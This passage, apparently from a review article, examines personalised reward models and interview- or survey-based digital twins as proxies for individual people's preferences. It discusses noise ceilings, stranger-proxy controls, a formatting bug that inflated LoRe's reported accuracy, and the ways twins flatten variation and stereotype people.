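The method also makes less confident predictions when the features favor different responses. Suppose a person's weights are 0.5 on each of two features. If response A is ahead of B by 1 on both, the average gap is 1 and the probability for A is 73%. If A is ahead by 3 on one feature and behind by 1 on the other, the average gap is still 1, but the probability falls to 65%. Lee and colleagues report that the method's probabilities matched actual choices better than a pooled model's in most settings. Oddly,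 though, the reduction is the same for someone who has shown in hundreds of comparisons that she values both features equally as for someone about whom the developer knows very little.

Another method addresses the shortage of data itself. Responses are easy to generate, but people's judgements of them are scarce, so *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has each person's proxy label a large common pool of single responses that nobody has judged.

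Xu and colleagues first have to make scores comparable between prompts. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the chosen response to the second. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the average of every pair towards zero, so that both pairs become roughly 0.5 and −0.5.

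Next, the developers estimate how likely each person is to choose a response with a given score. They label a response "liked" in that person's training data if the probability is high enough and "disliked" if it is low enough, and they discard the rest. The same response about sore knees can therefore count as liked for one participant and disliked for another. The developers then retrain the model on the real comparisons and these labels, and repeat the process. Xu and colleagues report gains over methods that use only the comparisons, but the extra labels are the model's own predictions, and nobody has asked the participants about those responses. If the model gets a participant's preferences wrong in the first round, later rounds can reinforce the mistake.

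### Profiles and personal text

Language models can also use a person's comparisons directly, without turning them into a vector. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a user's earlier choices into the prompt and trains the model across many users to predict further choices from them. The model can also first write a short description of the user, then base its answer on both the description and the choices. For example, if a user preferred taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl, the model might infer that the user is family-oriented.

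Singh and colleagues train the description step by rewarding descriptions that come close to the true one, which is available because each of their synthetic users starts out as a written persona. The training data contain more than a million artificial preferences. Real participants have no true description to compare with, but they could read and correct their generated one, which they can't do with a vector. A correction may not have its full effect, because the model's prompt still contains the original choices.

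Singh and colleagues also point out that N answers to either-or questions can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of person. Ten answers to a fixed set of questions can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 kinds, whatever the method. A proxy can be more specific than that only by relying on what it has learned about other people.

Written text gets around this limit because a page carries much more information than ten choices. Leike's simulated citizens share one fine-tuned model and differ only in the background text in the prompt, and many digital twins based on interviews work similarly. Developers can also fine-tune a model on one person's writing. To save storage, they usually leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each person. To use the model as a proxy, they show it two responses and ask which is better.

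The weakness of this approach is that the training doesn't involve judging anything. The model learns to predict a person's next word, but someone who writes terse emails may still like long explanations. Comparisons are closer to the task, so if a developer has both, the text is most useful for topics the comparisons don't cover.

### Adding a new participant

The designs also differ in what a developer stores for each person and in how much work it takes to add someone later.

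| Design | Stored for each person | Adding a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features (Barreto and colleagues, Bose and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues) | One weight per feature | Fit the weights to about 10 to 30 comparisons |
| Vector before the prompt (Li and colleagues) | A vector, or weights on cluster vectors | Use the generic vector; a personal one requires more training |
| Encoder (Poddar and colleagues, Lee and colleagues) | A distribution, or the weights computed from it | Run the encoder once on the person's comparisons |
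| Choices in the prompt (Singh and colleagues) | The choices, with or without a description | Put the choices into the prompt |
| Fine-tuning on personal text | An adapter | Collect text and train the adapter |

An encoder is the fastest option for large numbers of people. Lee and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per person for theirs, against 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient steps. At those rates, a million people would take ten minutes with the encoder and about a day or more with the other methods, but for a panel of a few hundred the difference is less than a minute. These times exclude the language model's processing of the comparisons.

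A more serious problem is that the shared part stays fixed when someone new joins. If a participant mainly cares whether an answer names its sources, and no feature measures that, the fitting procedure will approximate her choices using other features, such as brevity and caution. More comparisons from her would not help. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed qualities such as factuality. Training the shared part on many different people also helps. According to Barreto and colleagues' error bound, a fixed number of comparisons is most useful when each comes from a different rater.

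That advice is about how well the training data reflect the whole population. A single comparison reveals very little about the person who made it, so a developer who wants to represent 500 participants has good reason to collect data in two rounds. The first round collects a few comparisons from each person in a much larger group to learn the features, and the second collects several dozen from each participant to fit their weights.

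### Choosing the next question

A question that everybody answers in the same way uses up a participant's time and reveals nothing about her in particular. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each question in light of the earlier ones. They look for the pair of responses whose score gap is most uncertain, given what the person's answers have already established about her weights. The uncertainty of a pair is proportional to

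√(dᵀH⁻¹d), with H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI.

Here d is the difference between the features of the two new responses, d_s is the same difference for an earlier question s, p_s is the predicted probability that the person would choose the first response in question s, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The matrix H grows in the directions that earlier questions have covered, which lowers the uncertainty about similar pairs.

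The two answers about the sore knee differ by (0.5, −0.7). If this is the only question the participant has answered and β is 0.1, another pair with the same difference has an uncertainty of 1.6. A pair that differs by (0.7, 0.5) has an uncertainty of 2.7, so the developer should ask about that one. In such a pair, one answer is both shorter and more cautious than the other, for example "Rest it, and see a doctor if it swells" against a long, incautious training plan. In the first question, the participant had to choose between brevity and caution, so her choice could not show how much she values the two together.

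Shenfeld and colleagues generate responses with the desired features instead of searching for them. In their experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues select whole sets of questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. This halved the number of questions needed, though only in simulated control tasks, such as steering an agent to the place a user prefers.

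Selecting questions by uncertainty has a drawback for proxies that are meant to reflect real disagreement. This method rarely repeats a question, because the uncertainty about it falls once it has been asked. But repeated questions show whether a person has a settled preference or is in doubt. A developer who wants to know this should set aside some questions to repeat, even though the proxy will learn little from them.

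### Reporting doubt and abstaining

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the person has no preference or that the developer doesn't yet know which option the person prefers. Suppose that all the weights compatible with one participant's answers give a probability near 0.5. For another participant, half of the compatible weights give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1. Both proxies predict about 0.5 on average, but one more question could show which option the second participant prefers, while the developer would learn little from asking the first.

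To distinguish the two, a proxy has to keep a range of weights as well as the best estimate. The matrix H can provide this range. In the knee example, the gap between A and B was 0.33 after the participant's choice, which seems to favour A slightly. But if that choice is the only evidence, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6, which is too large to determine which answer she prefers. The distributions produced by the encoders of Poddar and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues could also provide this range.

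A developer could let a proxy abstain whenever the likely range of the gap includes zero. None of the methods described here does this for a finished proxy. Xu and colleagues come closest with a rule that discards doubtful labels, but they use it only during training, and their finished proxy ranks every pair it receives.

Abstention would also shift the collective result away from participants who have answered few questions or whose tastes the shared features describe badly, because their proxies would abstain most often. If every proxy must cast one vote, a vote made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. The developer could instead send the doubtful pairs to the participants. This would take up some of the time that proxies were meant to save, but the participants' answers would be the most useful ones for improving their proxies.

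## Tests on held-out choices

Researchers usually measure a proxy's fidelity, meaning how closely its judgements match the person's own, by fitting it to some of that person's comparisons and checking what share of the held-out choices it predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. Whether 70% is a good score depends on how well a pooled model, fitted to many people's comparisons, predicts the same choices, and on how often people would make the same choices if asked again.

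### The noise ceiling

No proxy can reliably predict choices that a person makes differently from one day to the next. Suppose that a participant picks her usual answer with probability q on every pair, and that her choices on separate occasions are independent. She repeats a choice if she picks the usual answer both times or the other answer both times, so her repeat rate is

R = q² + (1 − q)².

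The best possible proxy always predicts her usual answer and is right with probability q. Solving the equation for q gives the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any proxy could reach:

q = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

If she repeats 80% of her choices, the ceiling is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 89%.

The formula assumes that she is equally unsure about every pair, which is the most favourable case. Suppose she always makes the same choice on 60% of the pairs and picks at random on the other 40%. She still repeats 80% of her choices, but the best possible proxy is right only 80% of the time. When she is more unsure about some pairs than others, the ceiling can lie anywhere between the repeat rate and the value from the formula.

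Few researchers have measured repeat rates for preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The rate might also have been different if participants had not been allowed to answer that two responses were about the same. Participants were less consistent when they had called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" response, which raises the ceiling but leaves out close calls.

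The evidence for the datasets in the main tests is more indirect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that PRISM's median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Because the prompts were not identical, some of these differences may be justified, and they can't be converted into a ceiling. For the Reddit summaries, Dong and colleagues could only assume, by analogy with surveys, that people's consistency does not exceed 0.9. If 0.9 were the repeat rate, the ceiling would be at most 95%.

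Noise also makes the differences between methods look smaller. If people pick their usual answer 80% of the time, a proxy that predicts the usual answer 10 points more often scores only 6 points higher on their actual choices.

### Simulated and real people

Much of the evidence for personal reward models comes from simulated users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) builds its users from ten existing reward models. Each user scores a response by taking a weighted average of the ten models' scores, with weights drawn at random for each user. The user always prefers the response with the higher score, so the noise ceiling is 100%. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble humans. They defend the dataset as a testbed for development, since collecting human judgements at every stage is impractical.

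Xu and colleagues tested their method, which adds automatically labelled responses to each person's comparisons, on both simulated and real people. The table gives the accuracy for people whose comparisons helped train the shared part of the model. The pretrained reward model had no training on the dataset in question, and the pooled model was trained on everyone's comparisons.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons per person | Pretrained reward model | Pooled model | Proxies of Xu and colleagues |
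|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100, simulated | 45 | 81.6% | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50, simulated from human ratings | 50 | 67.0% | 63.0% | 71.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 20, real | 100 | 64.5% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19, real | 25 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 83.0% |

HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and each simulated user weighs these qualities differently. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

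On PersonalLLM, the proxies make about 60% fewer errors than the better of the two baselines, compared with 14% to 17% fewer on the other three datasets. One reason for the difference is that PersonalLLM's simulated users fit the method's assumptions, which real people may not. Each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of ten scores, and the proxies likewise combine shared features using personal weights. In the proxies of Xu and colleagues, as in those of *LoRe*, the weights must also be non-negative and add up to one.

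Noise is another reason. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in PersonalLLM, which would produce a repeat rate of 68%. Their proxies' accuracy fell from about 96% to 85%. The test choices must have been free of noise, since otherwise no method could be expected to score above 80%. If they had been as noisy as the training labels, the proxies would have scored about 71%, the same as on the Reddit summaries. Noise could therefore explain the whole gap between the two datasets, but nobody has measured how noisy the Reddit choices are.

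If the Reddit annotators had a repeat rate of 68%, the ceiling would be at most 80%, and the proxies would have covered at least 40% of the distance from the better baseline to the ceiling. With a repeat rate of 90% and a ceiling of 95%, the proxies would have covered about a fifth. The Chatbot Arena result of 83% is above 80%, so those visitors must repeat more than 68% of their choices, unless the result is due to luck. It may be, because the dataset had only 571 hidden comparisons from 38 people, and a gain of 2.7 points amounts to about 15 comparisons.

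Xu and colleagues also report confidence intervals for the gain over the strongest competing method, and most exclude zero. But they computed the intervals from five runs with different random seeds, so they measure how much the result varies between runs, not how much it would vary with another 20 people.

It is also unclear whether the gain on real people comes from learning what distinguishes them. On the Reddit summaries, the pooled model did worse than the pretrained one and varied by several points between runs, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues ran a similar test with far more data for each of their five Reddit annotators. All the methods, including the pooled model, did about equally well, except for one that put a few of the person's earlier choices into a small language model's prompt, which did worst. By contrast, the differences between methods reached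 36% among simulated users with strongly opposed preferences.

The results for newcomers are also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues fitted personal weights for people who had not contributed to the shared part. On HelpSteer2, accuracy was 71.2% for newcomers with 10 comparisons and 71.6% for users with 50. Either a few comparisons are enough to learn a person's weights, or the weights add little to accuracy.

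### Someone else's proxy as a control

To test whether a proxy has learned about a particular person or only which responses people in the dataset generally like, a researcher can also predict that person's hidden choices with the proxy of a randomly chosen other person. Both proxies have learned the general preferences from the same kind and amount of data, and they differ only in whose choices were used to personalise them. If a participant's own proxy scores 67% and a stranger's scores 60%, the 7-point difference comes from information about her. If both score 67%, her proxy hasn't learned anything useful about her in particular, no matter how much it outperforms the pretrained model.

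Comparing a personal model with a stranger's proxy is a better test of whether it contains individual information than comparing it with a pooled model. A personal model can contain real information about someone and still predict their choices less accurately than the pooled model, because it learned from less data. The comparison with the pooled model tests whether using the individual information improves predictions.

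Eldagla, Rane and colleagues ran both comparisons in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation from it. They used data from 1,029 participants in PRISM and 200 in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The Community Alignment participants had made a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than PRISM's participants.

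On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their hidden choices no better than another person's weights did. In Community Alignment, the full model scored about 67%, three points above the pretrained reward model. Setting everyone's personal deviation to zero changed this score by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the part of the model shared by everyone. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, so more data per person did not help.

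Eldagla and colleagues also fitted personal deviations from the shared weights for 60 newcomers. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the newcomers' choices. Adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy to 65.4% after 5 comparisons and 66.1% after 50.

A null result like this could also mean the method cannot find personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on simulated people with known preferences. In that test, a person's own weights beat a stranger's by 40 points. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with opposite signs for two groups of participants. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so about 15 comparisons per person are enough to detect a strong difference.

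One possible explanation is that real differences in preference are weaker than the planted ones, which were as opposed as preferences can be. Another is that the reward model's features do not capture the real differences. Eldagla and colleagues fitted all weights to the internal features of one pretrained reward model and planted the artificial preferences in those same features, so the method could find the planted preferences but miss the real ones. This is plausible because Barreto and colleagues found, with simulated raters, that features learned from pooled data did not capture the disagreement.

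Finally, there may be little left to predict. If Community Alignment's participants repeated their choices 68% of the time and their doubt was concentrated on certain pairs, the ceiling on accuracy could be as low as 68%, and the shared weights would almost have reached it. If their doubt was spread evenly, the ceiling would be 80%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Asking participants some of the questions again would help to narrow down the ceiling.

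The same researchers found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. It formatted the rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the chosen ones as plain text, so a model could pick the right response by checking for brackets. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, *LoRe*'s accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They write that, according to correspondence with *LoRe*'s developers, the error affected the published accuracies. The scores that Xu and colleagues obtained with *LoRe* on real people, between 65% and 81%, show no sign of this error.

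Xu and colleagues do not report a comparison with strangers' proxies in their main results. This comparison would be the most informative addition to their Reddit test, and it would require no new data.

### Pairs written to suit one user

Personal models might also fail on existing datasets because the two responses in a pair seldom differ in a way that matters more to one person than to another. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs that differ in this way. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one response that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated how well the responses covered the points, giving average scores of at least 4.8 out of 5 to the first kind and at most 1.5 to the second.

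The best general model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the intended response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic, without any information about the user. With the user's list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come from failing to infer what the user wants, not from noise in the data.

However, the users never compared the responses, so the test measures agreement with a written list, and the 98% is not a noise ceiling for people. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the responses from the same lists. The pairs differ in more than the listed points. The annotators rated the rejected responses somewhat lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" found the intended response in 61% to 65% of cases. A score of 65% therefore requires no understanding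 of the user, although Ma and colleagues take the result as evidence that style isn't a reliable shortcut.

They also tested methods for personalised reward models, trained on Chatbot Arena data. The most accurate was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, at 69% to 71%. Adding a written description of the user lowered its accuracy by one to three percentage points, though descriptions helped some of the other models. Most of these methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed to learn from a person's own comparisons, and each user in this test had only one question.

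High accuracy on such pairs may not make a reward model better for training. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to train a small language model and had another model grade its answers against the users' lists. Training with the least accurate of the six led to the second-best answers. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation this size could easily be due to chance.

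### Contested pairs and minority users

Average accuracy over all pairs gives a lot of weight to choices that need no proxy. Suppose that everyone agrees on 80 of 100 pairs and people split on the other 20. One proxy correctly predicts all 80 easy choices and 10 of the contested ones, while another predicts 72 easy choices and 18 contested ones. Both score 90%, but the first does no better than chance on the contested pairs, where developers would want a proxy.

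For the Reddit summaries, the majority's choice matches each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time, but all five agree on about half of the pairs. If that share holds for each annotator, the majority's choice matches the individual's in only 61% to 73% of the pairs where the annotators disagree. Even these figures overstate how well other people's choices predict an individual's, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

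Averages over people can hide failures in the same way. In the version of PersonalLLM that Dong and colleagues used, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33% of the pairs. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences. A separate model trained only on that user's choices captured them, while a model that shared most of its parameters across users only partly did. Sharing parameters makes it practical to build proxies for many people, but it can make them less accurate for people with unusual tastes.

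For real people, accuracy on contested pairs is harder to measure. In Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, and PRISM's participants mostly judged different pairs, so researchers can't tell from the data which choices others would have made differently. A suitable test would have many participants judge the same pairs, and judge some of them twice. It could then report accuracy on the pairs where participants disagree with each other but each makes the same choice both times.

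Fitting a model to one person's preferences can also make it worse at judging other things. Dong and colleagues started from a reward model trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, then fine-tuned it for individual users. Its accuracy on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% with simulated users, but hardly changed with the Reddit annotators, whose preferences are much more alike. A test on held-out choices would not detect this loss, but a proxy that supplies training data would pass it on to the shared model.

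## Studies that compare people with their digital twins

The proxies tested on held-out choices learned from at most a few hundred comparisons per person, and it was often unclear whether they had learned anything specific to that person. Digital twins start from much richer data. Researchers interview people for hours or ask them hundreds of questions, give the answers to a language model, and have it predict how each person would answer new questions. They then ask the people the same questions. Most of these questions come from surveys and psychology experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a twin would judge AI responses.

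### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the current version reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. Participants also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard US survey on topics such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

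The researchers removed survey questions that repeated something from the interview and never showed a twin the answer it had to predict. On 150 GSS questions, twins built only from a person's demographics matched that person's answers 60.4% of the time, only slightly better than the 59.3% from always giving the sample's most common answer. Twins built from the interview reached 69.4%, those built from other survey answers 69.3%, and those built from both 72.8%. When asked again, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Twins built from both sources therefore covered about two thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

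Most of this gain remained when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interview and survey data did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. People's statements about their values may not reveal much about what they do when money is involved.

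A conventional classifier with no language model scored 72.6% on the GSS, almost the same as the best twins. It used each person's demographics and other survey answers, but it was also trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. A developer who has many participants judge the same responses would also have such data, and might not need digital twins.

### Twins built from 500 questions

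*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,058 US adults who answered 500 questions on their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Each participant's digital twin received 412 of their answers. The other 88 questions, which came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of prices, tested the twins. Participants answered these 88 questions again at least two weeks later.

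Accuracy here is one minus the distance between two answers as a fraction of the scale's length, which gives partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins scored 71.7%, and the participants' own second answers scored 81.7%. Toubia and colleagues divide the first score by the second and report 87.7%, a ratio often called normalised accuracy.

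Much of the same team then brought participants back for 19 new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) analyses these studies together. Their 164 outcomes range from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. This time the researchers gave each twin all of the person's earlier answers. They also ran the same model with only demographic data and with no personal data.

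| Study | People | Twin built from | Random guessing | No personal data | Demographics only | Full twin | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (GSS) | 1,052 | Interview and survey answers | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 412 answers | 59.2% | — | — | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | About 500 answers | 62.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | — |

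The GSS figures count only exact matches, while the other two rows give credit for near misses, so figures should be compared only within a row. In the last row, twins based on hundreds of answers about a person were 0.2 percentage points more accurate than twins based on 14 demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. This shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for demographic twins and 0.08 for twins with no personal data. The personal data therefore contained a little information about how people differ.

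### High accuracy without personal information

A normalised accuracy of 88% and a correlation of 0.20 can describe twins that perform similarly. Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, that 80 say yes, and that 90 of the 100 would give the same answer two weeks later. A twin that always gives the most common answer, with no information about any individual, is right for 80 people. Its normalised accuracy is 80/90, or 89%.

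Now suppose that another set of twins answers no for 24 people: 12 of the 20 who said no and 12 of the 80 who said yes. It is again right for 80 people, but it has found 12 dissenters, when picking 24 people at random would find about five. Its correlation with the real answers is 0.42. The first set's correlation is undefined because its answers never vary.

Accuracy scores that give credit for near misses make a twin with no personal information look even better. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, always answering 4 gives an accuracy of 71%. In one of the studies by Peng and colleagues, on how strongly people felt a lack of control, full twins reached a correlation of 0.56 and demographic twins 0.11, but their accuracy was 91% and 89%. The full twins were much better at tracking how people differed from one another, but their answers were only slightly closer to the ones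 people gave.

Normalised accuracy also has no natural zero. On the GSS, the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of 75%, and on the Twin-2K-500 test random guessing has one of 72%. (An excellent twin could also score above 100%, because the noise ceiling can lie above the retest rate.)

Some published correlations look higher because researchers calculated them across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. If everyone rates honesty near 7 and rudeness near 1, a single generic twin will correlate highly with every person. According to Peng and colleagues, this explains the much higher correlations in the original version of the interview study.

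The correlation across people is the more informative number for evaluating a proxy annotator because, like the comparison with a stranger's proxy, it tests whether the proxy captures information specific to the person.

### Why some twins are more personal than others

Other twins have achieved higher correlations. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, again with credit for near misses, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. These results came from different language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Every model was more accurate with a person's verbatim past questions and answers than with a written summary of them.

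Better language models are unlikely to explain the difference. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none raised the average correlation above 0.23. A more plausible reason is that the German twins answered panel questions using answers to other panel questions, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests and economic tasks to predict reactions to new material. In the interview study, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the tested GSS questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten.

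If this is right, a life-story interview would be a poor predictor of whether someone likes a blunt answer about a sore knee, and their earlier judgements of similar responses would be a better one. But Eldagla and colleagues found nothing personal in such judgements, even with hundreds per person. People differ strongly in their religion and politics, and these differences tend to last, so they are easy to predict from related answers. Tastes in chatbot responses may be weaker or less settled.

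### Right totals from the wrong people

Individual fidelity means that each twin answers as its own person would. Population fidelity means that the twins' combined answers match those of the whole group, for example in the share of people who favour a policy. Randomly reassigning a perfect set of twins to different people would remove individual fidelity but leave population fidelity unchanged.

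Something close to this happens in real data. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500. In one, people are more willing to choose a risky option when the wording stresses losses instead of gains. This effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, which looks like a good match. But among those who had seen the same wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median across the comparisons was 0.03. (Single answers are noisy, so even a person's own second answer would not correlate perfectly with the first.)

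The highest correlation was 0.26. Wang and colleagues calculate that, even under ideal conditions, adding twins with that correlation to a study would improve its precision only as much as recruiting 7% more people. In the same comparison, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction, so accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy about averages, or the reverse.

Researchers can also try to match only a survey's totals. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) first have a language model write many invented profiles with varied attributes, such as political ideology or attitude to risk. A language model then answers a survey's questions as each profile. The researchers use regression to weight the profiles so that the weighted answers match the published totals on some of the questions. Most profiles get a weight of zero and are dropped. The researchers then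 test the remaining group on questions not used in the regression.

Across 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, the mean squared error on these questions was 0.014, at a cost of about 80 cents per survey. If the error is averaged over answer options, the predicted share choosing an option was typically off by about 12 percentage points. The error was lower than with the other prompting methods tested, but the results were still a rough estimate of public opinion.

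None of the profiles represents a real person, and very different groups can produce the same totals. Suppose that 70% of a population would accept a chatbot's joke about politicians and 40% would accept one about religion. It could be that 40% accept both, 30% accept only the joke about politicians, and 30% accept neither. Or 10% could accept both, 60% only the joke about politicians, and 30% only the joke about religion. A regression on the totals cannot distinguish these cases. This may not matter if an aggregation rule needs only the share of people who prefer each response, and developers could then avoid collecting personal data. But participants cannot use such an ensemble to see how a response was judged on their behalf.

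Accurate individual predictions can likewise produce wrong totals. If each of 100 people has a 55% chance of accepting a vaccine, the best guess for each person is acceptance, so the predicted acceptance rate is 100%. In Twin-2K-500, about 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did. Adding up probabilities instead of best guesses would remove part of this error if the probabilities are accurate.

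Commercial tests suggest that even the totals are least reliable for new questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes four experiments by the survey company Verasight. In one of them, simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by up to 12.8 points. The difference may arise because language models' training data includes many polls on the president. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that their twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one.

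Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that the survey platform Prolific ran a test with 996 US participants and concluded that simulated respondents are suitable only for exploratory research. Verasight and Prolific both sell access to human respondents, while three of the researchers behind the interview study co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour.

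### A framework for evaluating twins

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs the Global Dialogues, large international consultations on the future of AI, and proposes to use their data as a benchmark. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test in which a language model receives the profile of a group, such as urban women aged 18 to 25 in the United States, and the percentages of that group who chose each answer to several earlier questions. The model then predicts the percentages for a new question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a chatbot. The score depends on how close the prediction is to the real answers.

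The framework tests how well the model predicts a group's answers (accuracy), whether it uses new information about the group (adaptability), and whether it does equally well for different groups (representativeness). The announcement describes a pilot and contains no results.

Despite the framework's name, this tests population fidelity for small populations. Twins would pass even if they were assigned to the wrong people within a group. CIP also describes a goal for individuals, the "Volitional Turing Test", in which a person could not distinguish a twin's choices from their own. To measure that, the benchmark would have to score predictions for individual participants, ideally alongside a retest, which it does not do.

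### Too little variation and too much stereotype

Twins tend to differ from one another less than people do. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the people's for 154 of 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were on average 0.25 away from those of the people they represented, 0.18 from those of a model with no personal data, and 0.13 from those of twins given only demographics. The hundreds of answers given to each full twin had moved it a little way from the generic model, mostly towards the stereotype of the person's group.

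Park and colleagues found the same tendencies in their demographic twins, but much weaker ones in the twins built from interviews and surveys. The standard deviation was 70% of the participants' for the demographic twins and 87% for the richer twins. The demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time, whereas the richer twins agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with their person 73% of the time. The richer twins also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a prediction based on demographics. The two studies used different models, inputs and questions, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference in their results.

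Digital twins also make people seem more ideologically consistent than they are. In the interview study, the average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among their demographic twins and 0.38 among twins built from richer data. A conservative participant with an unusual view for a conservative on one issue may therefore have a twin that agrees with most conservatives instead.

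Twins can also be too accurate on factual questions. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number. Such a proxy might reward a response for stating a fact correctly, even if the participant could not have checked that fact. This may improve the training data, but it does not represent the participant.

Other deviations are systematic. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins gave more socially desirable answers than people did and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Averaging over many twins would not remove a tendency they all share.

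### People whom twins fit worse

The twins in those studies were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. The twins may fail to represent everyone else, but some groups may also answer less consistently, which would make them harder for any method to predict.

Park and colleagues' retest helps to separate the two explanations. With demographic twins, the gap in GSS accuracy between the best-fitting and worst-fitting political groups was 7.9 points. With twins built from interviews and surveys, it fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers. For education, the richer data reduced the accuracy gap from 6.9 points to 2.7, while the consistency gap was 3.5. The richer data therefore removed most of the disadvantage that people's own inconsistency did not explain, at least on these questions.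 For religious attendance, however, the accuracy gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

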